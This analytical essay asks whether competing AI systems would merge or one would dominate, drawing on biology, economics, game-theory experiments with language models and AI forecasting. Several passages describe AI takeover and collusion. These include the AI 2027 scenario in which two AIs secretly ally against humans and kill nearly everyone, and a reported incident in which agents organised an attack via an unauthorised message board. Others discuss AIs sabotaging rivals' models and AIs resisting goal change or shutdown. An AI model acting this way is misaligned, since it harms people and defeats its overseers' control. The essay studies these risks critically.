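Biologists long assumed that division of labour evolves only when specialising brings accelerating returns, so that twice the effort at a task produces more than twice the result. In *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021) explain that returns can accelerate when a task takes a lot of effort before it produces anything, or when two tasks interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis produces oxygen, which degrades the enzymes that capture nitrogen, so it helps if different cells do each job.

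Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, found that the shape of a group can favour specialisation even without accelerating returns. In their model, each cell divides its effort between survival and reproduction, and its output of offspring is the product of the two. Cells can help each other survive but can't reproduce for each other.

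In a ring of four cells, each cell divides the survival benefits it produces equally among itself and its two neighbours. If returns are proportional to effort and every cell splits its effort evenly between survival and reproduction, each produces 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, and the group produces 1. If full-time helpers and full-time reproducers instead alternate around the ring, each reproducer receives a third of the output of two helpers, so the group produces 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33. When returns diminish slightly, the specialised group still produces more, at 1.33 compared with 1.15 for the unspecialised group.

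The gain from specialising depends on the helpers not being next to each other. If all four cells shared with one another, each helper would waste a quarter of its output on the other helper, and the group would produce 1, the same as with no specialists.

The ring works only if the cells can coordinate who does what. When Cooper and colleagues made cells choose their roles at random, division of labour evolved only with accelerating returns. The commentary *Losing out to improve group fitness* notes that this could limit the importance of group shape in nature, because coordination probably evolves after division of labour. This is a small obstacle for AI systems with a single owner, because a developer can assign roles to copies of its model. Rival companies would have to negotiate over roles. A company that gave up training its own models in order to specialise in something else would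 depend on its partner, as a helper cell depends on the reproducers.

Cooper and colleagues also find that individuals can gain from specialising if they already differ in what they do well, as partners from different species often do. This seems the most relevant case for rival AI systems. If one company's system were much better at chemistry and another's at law, they could gain by working together, but they could get most of that gain by selling each other services.

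According to the size-complexity hypothesis, larger groups divide labour more. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers in ants* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 546 ant species. In some of these species, workers are about the size of their queen and can reproduce sexually, while in others they are sterile and 300 times smaller. The study found that larger colonies favoured more division of labour.

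Size may have a different effect in other animals. *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* suggests that selection for division of labour is stronger in small groups, where extra productivity makes more difference to survival. In the simulated microbes of *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms*, small groups of clones were also more likely to evolve coordinated roles. So biology doesn't show a general pressure for bigger groups to specialise more, let alone for groups to combine in order to specialise.

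Conflict of interest usually makes division of labour less likely. In the same microbe simulations, division of labour became rarer as relatedness fell. But labour may still be divided despite a lot of conflict if cooperation is essential for survival or reproduction, according to the University of Oxford's *The evolution of division of labour*. AI companies might be in this position if none could afford the next generation of computers alone, but so far several have paid for their own.

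### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy and sell everything on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, such as finding prices and negotiating contracts. A firm avoids these by organising work internally, and it grows until organising one more transaction inside would cost as much as carrying it out on the market. Managers find it harder to use resources well as a firm grows, so firms stop growing before one owns everything.

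In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would remove much of this limit. Employees have their own interests, so they may hide information, avoid work or compete for promotion, and firms spend a lot on monitoring them. If all the workers were AGIs that shared the chief executive's aims, almost all of these costs would disappear, and firms could grow much larger. Bostrom made a similar point earlier in *Superintelligence*, adding that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe.

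Dai also thinks that AGI could combine specialisation with loyalty more easily than copied human minds could. A firm that copied the best person for each job would have workers with different values. Copies of an AGI could learn different jobs and probably keep the same values. If so, an AI firm would face less tension between specialising and staying united than most human organisations do.

A simple calculation shows what lower coordination costs would do. Suppose a firm runs n units that share a fixed cost F, and that the coordination cost of each unit rises in proportion to the size of the firm. The average cost of a unit is then

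F/n + cn

which is lowest when n = √(F/c). If F is 100 and c is 1, the best size is 10 units. If AI makes coordination a hundred times cheaper, so that c is 0.01, the best size is 100. The firm becomes ten times larger, but it still has a limit unless c is zero. This may be little comfort to competitors, because if the whole market had room for only 50 units, one firm could supply it most cheaply.

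How close c could get to zero depends on how much of the cost comes from conflicting interests. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the post with Dai, noted that people in large companies also struggle because the overall plan is too complicated for any of them to understand. Even perfectly loyal AGIs would have to communicate the plan to one another. Dai replied that a giant company could let each division operate like a separate firm and intervene only when there was something to gain. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are a significantly larger problem, while Dai remained somewhat unsure.

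Shah also objected that if each division became the only supplier in its field, the company would have nothing to compare it with and might not notice that the division was inefficient. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts for each division and closing those that lost money without benefiting the others. But a monopoly can stay profitable for a long time while doing its job badly, so this wouldn't fully replace competition.

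### Suppliers, competitors and countries

One of the economies of scale Dai mentions comes from mergers between monopolies in different industries. Suppose buyers want 12 − P units of a product when its price is P. One monopoly makes a component and sells it to another, which sells the finished product, and neither has any other costs. Each adds its own markup, so the final price is 9 and their combined profit is 27. If they merge, their most profitable price is 6, which raises their profit to 36 and saves buyers 3 per unit.

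These two companies have a good reason to merge, but they are supplier and customer, not rivals. Two competitors would instead gain from merging because they could stop undercutting each other and raise prices. That harms buyers, and competition law exists partly to prevent it. Dai thinks the law might allow monopolies in different industries to merge. Shah guesses that judges would follow the spirit of the law and block such mergers, though neither claims to be an expert.

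Dai's larger prediction is that some countries will put their whole economies under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a single leader, and then outcompete those that refuse. Shah asked what countries compete for, since an inefficient one doesn't usually vanish. Dai answered that inefficient countries would lose bargaining power and control of resources, and that wars or the desire for prestige would add to the pressure. As a precedent, he noted that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He also called that episode a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

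Even if Dai is right about efficiency, it isn't clear that one country would dominate. If several countries had similarly capable AGI and all found that central control worked best, there could be several centralised countries. Economies of scale would then have removed competition within each country but not between them. To dominate, one country would also need much better AI than the others, or a size advantage that kept growing.

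### When a small lead grows

Whether a lead grows depends on how growth responds to size. Suppose that two rivals both grow according to

dK/dt = rK^α

Here K is a rival's size, measured in computing power or anything else it can reinvest, r sets the overall speed, and α describes the returns to size. Dividing by K gives the percentage growth rate, rK^(α − 1). In percentage terms, the larger rival grows more slowly than the smaller one when α is below 1, at the same rate when α is 1, and faster when α is above 1.

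If the leader starts with a size of 1.1 and the follower with 1, the lead changes like this:

| α | Lead at the start | Lead when the follower has grown 4 times | Lead when the follower has grown 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1.5 | 10 per cent | 22 per cent | 250 per cent |

When α = 1, growth is exponential and the leader remains 10 per cent larger than the follower, though the absolute gap grows. When α = 1.5, the leader in the model reaches infinite size by the time the follower has grown to about 460 times its starting size. Nothing real can grow to infinite size, so α would have to fall at some point, and the follower's chances would depend on what the leader had done by then.

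Economists have reasons to think AI could raise α. In a standard model, an economy with capital K and labour L produces K^a L^(1 − a), where a is often around 1/3. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the capital increases output by only about 26 per cent. But if AI can do the workers' jobs, an owner can double the labour too, which doubles output and makes α equal to 1. If a larger economy also leads to better technology, α can exceed 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews arguments of this kind, as well as objections such as bottlenecks, regulation and people's preference for things made by humans.

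These arguments apply to a whole economy, and a single company's α may be lower. When one company's inventions spread to its competitors, they raise everyone's growth rate. In the simplest case, the rivals always grow at the same percentage rate, so a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent however fast the economy grows. An invention helps a company pull ahead only while its competitors can't use it.

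Millidge thinks that runaway self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself, would need returns that are at least proportional, and that most real-world returns diminish. This is a reason to doubt that runaway self-improvement will happen but doesn't rule it out, because he presents it as a general observation, not as a measurement of AI research.

The head start and the speed of growth also matter. If α is 1 and capability doubles every D months, starting T months earlier makes the leader larger by a factor of

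2^(T/D)

With a three-month head start, the leader is ahead by a factor of only about 1.2 if doubling takes a year, but 8 if it takes a month and about 8,000 if it takes a week. Improvements to the software around a model might come that fast. Doubling every week would be much harder to sustain if each step required months of training, or more chips and power stations.

Even a leader with a large advantage has to turn it into control before its rivals catch up. It could try to break into their computers and delete or quietly corrupt their models, which might take days if their security was poor. Gaining political power or buying up the world's chips would probably take years. So a winner needs some combination of a long enough lead, strong returns to self-improvement, a short doubling time and rivals that are easy to attack. Weaker rivals might also join forces against the leader, as states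 have often done.

All of this describes conquest rather than merger. The model gives no reason for equals to merge, but it suggests how unequal rivals might. A follower that saw itself falling further behind every month might accept a takeover on poor terms while it still had something to offer, though the leader might prefer to wait.

### Tests of one agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on six kinds of task. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. In the four kinds of team, members worked separately and pooled their answers, reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or reported to a coordinator while also talking among themselves. The table gives the best and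 worst results reported for any kind of team.

| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +81 per cent | +57 per cent |
| Finding information on the web | +9 per cent | −35 per cent |
| Office work | +6 per cent | −11 per cent |
| Command-line computing tasks | +2 per cent | −19 per cent |
| Fixing software | −2 per cent | −15 per cent |
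| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39 per cent | −70 per cent |

The teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at the effects on its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps had to be done in order. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team gave these steps to different members and added an unnecessary inventory check, so dividing the work took more effort than it saved.

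The number of turns per task rose quickly with coordination. Teams with a coordinator took about 28, compared with 7 for a single agent, and the researchers' fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. When they tried different team sizes with one of the smaller Google models, teams of seven did best and larger teams did worse.

This is evidence for Shah's side of the argument with Dai. The agents in each team were working on the same task for the same user, with no careers or salaries to protect, yet coordination still added a lot of overhead. Some of that overhead may be temporary. The agents communicated in ordinary text, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models could one day share their internal representations directly, which might be much more efficient.

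The researchers also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This held for 94 per cent of the combinations of model and test they checked for software and command-line tasks, but each of those tests used only 20 problems. Their estimate of the effect across all six kinds of task also became much less certain when they accounted for having only six. All the models in the main experiments date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds, teams will help stronger models less on the same tasks, but stronger models will also be able to attempt harder tasks, where teams may help again.

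Each team in the main comparison used models from one company and served one user, so the results are about how to organise work within a system. A company could use one agent for planning and fifty for finance without becoming more or less likely to join with a competitor.

A smaller part of the study bears more directly on whether rivals would gain by uniting. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, some from different companies, on finding information on the web. The mixed teams with a coordinator did worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, by 12.6 percentage points on average. The mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of the stronger member. If the companies' models had complementary talents, like the partners in an egalitarian transition, some of these teams should have done much better. However, this was only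 one task, and models trained for very different specialities might give another result.

Keeping agents separate may also have an advantage. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent learning alone tends to settle into repeating what already works, whereas competitors would keep giving it new problems. AlphaStar, which reached the level of champions in the video game StarCraft II, trained against several pools of opponents that forced it to learn different strategies. This suggests that an AI system with no rivals could stagnate. But one developer ran all of AlphaStar's opponents, so a single owner can create competition without independent rivals.

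### Money, chips and open models

Training the most advanced models has become very expensive. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, gives estimates of about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. These costs favour a few large companies, because a developer must pay them before it earns anything and can then run the finished model for millions of customers.

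They have also tied AI developers to cloud computing companies. Grogan describes two blocs, one in which Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and another in which Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google had also invested. Much of this money returns to the investors as payment for computing. These links are mostly between suppliers and customers, like the two monopolies with their separate markups, and OpenAI and Anthropic still compete with each other.

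Google develops its own AI models and also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains a little when a competitor does well. Relatedness has roughly the same effect in animals, which gain in evolutionary terms when their relatives reproduce. If every AI company owned large parts of all the others, they would have much less reason to compete. Google's partial stake in one competitor is far from that, and competition authorities would probably intervene before the other companies bought similar stakes.

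Grogan thinks the advantage of scale is disappearing anyway, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. By his account, Meta's Llama 3 models matched GPT-4 for most practical purposes. Meta released the first of them in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4 came out. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's reported training cost was under $6 million.

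This evidence is weaker than Grogan makes it sound. The $6 million doesn't include the research and experiments before the final training run. Two cases are also too few to establish how far behind open models usually are, and a competitor that matches last year's best model hasn't necessarily caught up with this year's. Investors evidently still expected size to pay off, since Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Grogan attributes such valuations largely to the circular flow of money between cloud companies and developers, which could explain part of them, but it's hard to tell how much.

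Still, open models make it difficult for a leader to keep its advantages to itself, and α can be above 1 for the leader alone only if it does. They also give governments a way to stay independent. Grogan points out that a government with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the developer decides, whereas a company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers. A country worried about depending on foreign AI may therefore accept a somewhat weaker system it controls, even if joining a larger one would be more efficient.

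## AI systems that share or merge their goals

A government that keeps its own weaker AI system gives up some efficiency because it doesn't trust its partners' intentions. Conflicts of interest also did a lot to keep cells and animals from merging. Premise 3 is that these conflicts matter less among AI systems. This may be true because copies of one system can start with identical goals, and systems with different goals might be able to combine them. Sharing or merging goals goes further than coordination, in which agents act together but keep their own goals and can stop when cooperating no longer suits them.

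### Copies that accept deletion

In 2010, Shulman wrote about whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He argued that competition would turn groups of copies into superorganisms, whose members act for the group as the cells of a body do.

People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. The owner of an emulation could save it at its best moment, then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Owners could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist deletion, so these methods favour emulations that put the group first. If copying drove wages down to the cost of running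 the hardware, even a modest advantage would let such groups outbid everyone else for computers.

Shulman expects some people to accept these terms. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about one another. If emulation A makes copies B and C and values them equally, A does best when B and C value each other equally.

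Copying would make an AI's loyalty easier to check. An owner could put one saved version through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect its software directly. Every copy would then start with the loyalties the tests had found. Experience might later change a copy's values, so each would work for a limited time before a fresh copy replaced it. A government could staff its army, police and civil service this way.

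Superorganisms would also have an advantage in conflict. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a first strike, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss would be no worse than its daily deletions. It would have to grow tenfold to recover, which would take about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks if its hardware doubled every three weeks. The threat of retaliation would therefore not deter it. This advantage would help it conquer its rival, but would give the two powers no reason to merge unless one surrendered.

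Shulman's peaceful route to a singleton relies on inspection. Two hostile countries, each run by copies of a different emulation, could form teams with copies of both emulations to look for treaty violations. The teams would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering and let them send only short, public messages. Regularly resetting them to a saved state would stop them from using what they had learned against the country they were inspecting. Other superorganisms could join until the arrangement covered the world.

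That would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but each superorganism would keep its own goals. In Shulman's argument, only copies of one original share goals completely, and those copies, like the cells of a clonal body, were never rivals.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson replied a year later in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He points out that successful species and organisations enforce shared values strongly at small scales and much less at large ones. Values are more unified in one animal's brain than across its family, and more unified in a firm than in a nation.

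Hanson reads Shulman as treating values like a small file, so that giving every part of a system the same values takes no more storage than giving each part different ones. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. If parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

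Using only short-lived copies of one central emulation avoids the drift but slows innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the best generalist may be worse at every job than that job's specialist. Hanson also has doubts about breeding for loyalty, because genes and culture have long been fitting human minds to loyal teams, and making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

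He thinks that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains anyway. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and efficient farmers have outcompeted others without needing shared values. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Finding minds that accept this deal takes much less selection than finding minds devoted to a superorganism. Superorganisms would also need property rights, to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by other people's copies. Extending those rights to their own members would take little extra effort.

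Hanson concludes that Shulman has at most shown that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's. Hanson later added that all the workers in a range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and would therefore coordinate a bit better. He saw no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

Some of these objections are weaker for today's AI than for emulations. One language model can draft contracts and write software with the same parameters, so its developer doesn't have to choose between specialists and a common mind. Developers can also test a loyal mind and then copy it, which evolution could not do. But the objection about scale still seems right. A company might run millions of copies with the same goals, but its rivals' systems wouldn't share those goals, because the rivals train them to serve someone else.

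### A successor with both sets of goals

Wei Dai's proposal in *trade or merge?* (2008) deals with systems that start out with different goals. It begins with a trade-off like Coase's. Two companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, but if they merge, they have more trouble with staff who pursue their own interests.

Two AIs could avoid that second problem. They would build a third AI and give it all their information and property. Suppose that U_A and U_B are their utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome according to how good each AI considers it. The successor would maximise

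wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

where w is the weight on A's goals. Each original would need to check the successor only once, during construction, and Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. This would be fusion in the full sense, because only one agent would remain and it would pursue the goals of both.

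In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argues that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson had hoped they would rely on the same laws that protect human property. Dai also points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't, and he worries that this would make safe AIs less competitive. The same point limits his forecast, because AIs can't merge without their developers' agreement while the developers keep that kind of control.

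### Which weights both sides would accept

Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units of resources. If they fight, they destroy 36 units and the winner takes the remaining 64. Both know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each values resources at the square root of the amount it gets, so each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before.

Fighting is worth 0.6 × √64, or 4.8, to A and 0.4 × √64, or 3.2, to B. A therefore accepts any merger that spends at least 4.8², or about 23, units on its goals, and B needs at least 3.2², or about 10. A successor with weight w on A's goals would give them a share of

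w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight on A's goals | Units for A's goals | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 16 | 3.9 | 9.2 | A prefers to fight |
| 0.4 | 31 | 5.5 | 8.3 | Both accept |
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | Both accept |
| 0.6 | 69 | 8.3 | 5.5 | Both accept |
| 0.7 | 84 | 9.2 | 3.9 | Both accept |
| 0.8 | 94 | 9.7 | 2.4 | B prefers to fight |

Both systems prefer merging to fighting at any weight between about 0.35 and 0.75. Over that range A's share rises from 23 units to 90, so the division of two thirds of everything they own depends on how they bargain. The economist John Nash proposed choosing the point that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, which here gives a weight of about 0.54 and 58 units for A. B could propose a different rule that favoured it more, and the numbers don't determine which rule to use.

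A treaty that gave A 58 units and B 42 would be worth exactly as much to each of them as a merger. So in this example they have a reason to make peace, but they have a reason to merge only if a treaty would be harder to enforce than a merger would be to verify.

### Partners who disagree about the facts

A and B agreed about who would probably win, but in practice partners often have different beliefs as well as different goals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what a shared machine should do in that case, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops the result.

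In one example, Alice and Bob ask a robot to divide a cake that none of them has seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it's green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this policy, which is really a bet on the cake's colour.

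No fixed weights can produce that policy. A robot that puts more than two thirds of the weight on Alice always gives her the cake, one that puts less than a third on her always gives it to Bob, and anything in between leads it to split the cake. Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to move. After the robot makes a series of observations, the ratio of the weights should be

w_A × P_A : w_B × P_B

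where P_A and P_B are the probabilities that the two partners' beliefs gave to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1, which is enough for Alice to get all of it.

Over time, this can leave one partner with almost no influence. Suppose A gave a 60 per cent probability to each of ten independent events that happened, and B gave each of them 40 per cent. The ratio of their weights is then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The merged agent now works almost entirely for A, much as if A had conquered B, although both agreed to the terms because each expected to be the better forecaster.

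Critch and Russell say that such a contract helps only if both sides still honour it once the bets are settled. Their proof also assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs, and it doesn't cover partners who stay active after building the machine. If two nations can't agree on what a shared AI should do, each may race to build its own. Critch wanted to make joint ownership more attractive, which could prevent such an arms race.

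### Hidden strengths, unreadable goals and holdouts

The bargain over 100 units can fail when the two sides disagree about their strength. If A and B were each 90 per cent sure of winning, each would want at least (0.9 × 8)², or about 52, of the 100 units, so no weights would satisfy both. Less confidence is enough to prevent a merger when fighting destroys less. If the conflict destroyed 10 units instead of 36, 75 per cent confidence on each side would be enough.

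Showing the other side proof of its strength would help, but it can put an AI at a disadvantage. If an AI demonstrated a flaw it had found in its rival's computers, the rival would then fix it. An AI that is weaker than it looks also has good reason to avoid a test.

Verifying goals may be harder still. Developers can't yet reliably read an AI system's goals from its parameters, and those goals may not be stored in one part that a successor could take over. A defender of Premise 3 can say that AIs with clear, separable goals would merge more easily and so outcompete the rest. That might happen if merging brings a large enough advantage, but for now developers choose designs mainly for performance.

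Holdouts become a problem when there are more than two parties. Suppose ten AIs would save a total of 100 units by merging and ending their arms race, but only if all ten join. If each refuses to join for less than 20 units, the demands add up to 200 and the merger fails, even though all of them would gain from an equal split of 10 units each.

Dai noticed a related difficulty with the last merger. Minds that can't build a joint successor could instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party to check that each had done it. When only two minds are left, there is no third party, so he thought the process might stop there. This matters for Premise 4, which requires the final merger to happen too.

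### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects the goals inside a merged agent to keep competing. In *Coalitional agency*, he builds on Bostrom's argument that most agents have a reason to keep their present goals, because an agent that changes its goals will probably stop pursuing the old ones. AIs might therefore resist having their goals absorbed into something simpler.

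Ngo has also criticised the weighted average itself. If Alice and Bob each value every extra slice of cake as much as the last, an agent that maximises a weighted average gives all of it to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, and a tiny bribe can decide it. Other researchers answered that this needn't bother Alice or Bob, because the merged agent would give cake to whoever was easier to supply, and both would get more on average. Ngo replied that each would then have a strong reason to lie about how hard they were to supply, and that whoever learned they would get none would want to break the deal.

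Ngo prefers procedures that reward honesty, such as letting one partner cut the cake and the other choose. Partners could also vote or take charge of different decisions. His critics object that whenever such a procedure departs from a weighted average of the partners' goals, some other arrangement would leave both better off. That's correct if the partners have the same beliefs and can trust each other's reports. Ngo's procedures are for partners who can't trust each other's reports, which is more likely between rivals. But a coalition formed this way is more like a federation than a single organism. Its members keep separate interests, so the potential conflicts Bourke describes would remain.

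### The merger in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how an American and a Chinese system might merge. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 400,000 linked copies of a system called Agent-5. A Chinese developer, DeepCent, has a weaker system called DeepCent-2. Both systems have goals that their makers didn't intend, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they persuade their governments to end an arms race by replacing both systems with a successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

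In the scenario, the two AIs could make the replacement safe for both by installing the successor in stages while monitoring each other. If one side broke the agreement when the work was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own computers that already ran the successor, as well as all of its opponent's. Hiding data centres would also be risky, because the successor would search for them. These protections work only if the successor actually carries out the compromise. According to the scenario, designing such a successor is impossible today but will be easy once researchers know how to align superintelligent AI.

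Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could merge their goals. DeepCent-2 would have to check the work of a far more capable partner that had a strong incentive to deceive it. Gatlen also estimates, from intuition, a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them accurately. He suggests a lottery instead. Suppose that in a fight Agent-5 had a 40 per cent chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 10 per cent chance, with a 50 per cent chance that both were destroyed. If they agreed instead to delete one of them at random, with an 80 per cent chance that Agent-5 survived, both would double their chances of survival. The lottery would not merge their goals, because the survivor would keep its original ones, and somebody would have to enforce the result.

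A follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind it. According to a comment on the scenario's LessWrong page, its version of Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another to 50 per cent, and enforces the limits with robots. Those AIs remain separate under a common authority, much like the states in Wendt's world state.

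None of this is evidence that AIs will merge. *AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and a detailed story can be easy to believe even when each of its steps is doubtful.

### How AI systems cooperate now

Researchers have mostly used simple games to study coordination among AI systems. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in this game, though they differ widely. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection.

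Newer models also differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models from seven companies, which played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In games where players' interests align and they mainly have to match each other's choices, the models' scores were close, with a standard deviation of 6 per cent of the average. In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means giving up a gain for the other player's benefit, Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time and Google's 8 to 57 per cent. Some models defected throughout, some cooperated to the end, and others cooperated until the last round and then defected.

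Copies don't automatically treat each other as one agent either. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a game in which players contribute to a common pool that benefits all of them. The experimenters told some models that they were playing against themselves, which changed contributions by at most 4 points. With one exception, models prompted to care about the group gave less when told this, and models prompted to be selfish gave more. When four copies of the same model actually played together, Claude Sonnet 4 gave more if it knew it was playing with copies of itself, but GPT-4o showed no clear effect. Identical parameters evidently aren't enough for Shulman's argument, because a copy's instructions also affect what it tries to do.

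*The AI in the Mirror* studied single groups. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) added competition between groups to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two of the three small models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, needed both repeated play and rivalry between groups to keep cooperating. The third, Cogito, cooperated more overall, perhaps because it understood the game less well. The results for Qwen3 and Phi-4 fit the biologists' account of between-group competition, but the effect depends on having a rival group.

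Dai expects more capable AI systems to coordinate better, partly because coordination would be such an advantage. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that capability alone probably won't produce this coordination. Developers mostly train AI on fixed data and tests, but once deployed, it interacts with people and other systems that react to what it does. In one of the paper's examples, rival booking systems make false reservations to secure tables, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go hungry while tables stay empty. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to train and test AI among others that adapt. This is a position paper, and its argument applies to current training methods, which developers could change. The paper also cites pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating, which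 shows that some AI systems can coordinate while remaining competitors.

The Hugging Face attack involved coordination on a much larger scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had organised the attack through an unauthorised shared message board, though not all of the agents on it took part. The agents came from one developer, so the incident is a warning about how well related systems can work together, but much weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would do the same.

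## Why competing species persist and whether AI systems would

Even if rival AI systems never merge, only one would remain if the best of them displaced all the others. Premise 4 is that no lasting force prevents this. Ecologists have spent about a century looking for such forces among species that compete for food, light and space. Their results apply more directly to conquest than to fusion, but they also matter for fusion because a system that can survive alongside a stronger rival has less reason to accept a takeover.

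### Complete competitors

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two species live in the same place and in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. Hardin's illustration is a bank that pays one depositor 2 per cent interest and another 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half of each depositor's savings. The depositor with the better rate eventually ends up with everything, although if they start with equal savings, it takes about 70,000 years for that depositor to have a thousand times as much as the other.

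Hardin thought the principle applied to companies as well. Unrestrained competition leaves a single winner, so companies that doubt they will win form cartels or sell something slightly different, and societies pass laws against monopoly.

The principle is hard to test, because when two species coexist, a believer can always say they differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin accepted that testing the principle by itself would be circular, and compared it to Newton's first law, which physicists can test only as part of a larger theory. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science*, called the principle a "trite maxim" that could lead people to neglect important evidence. Experiments sometimes produce exclusion reliably. Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade, and one always eliminated the other. But which species survived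 varied, even when he kept the conditions as constant as he could.

Algae in lakes and oceans look like a counterexample. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how tens of species of microscopic algae can live in a small volume of water when they all need much the same nutrients and turbulence keeps mixing them. Nutrients are scarce in summer, so competition should be severe and one species should displace the rest. Yet sediments from one pond in Connecticut show that several common algae coexisted there for long periods.

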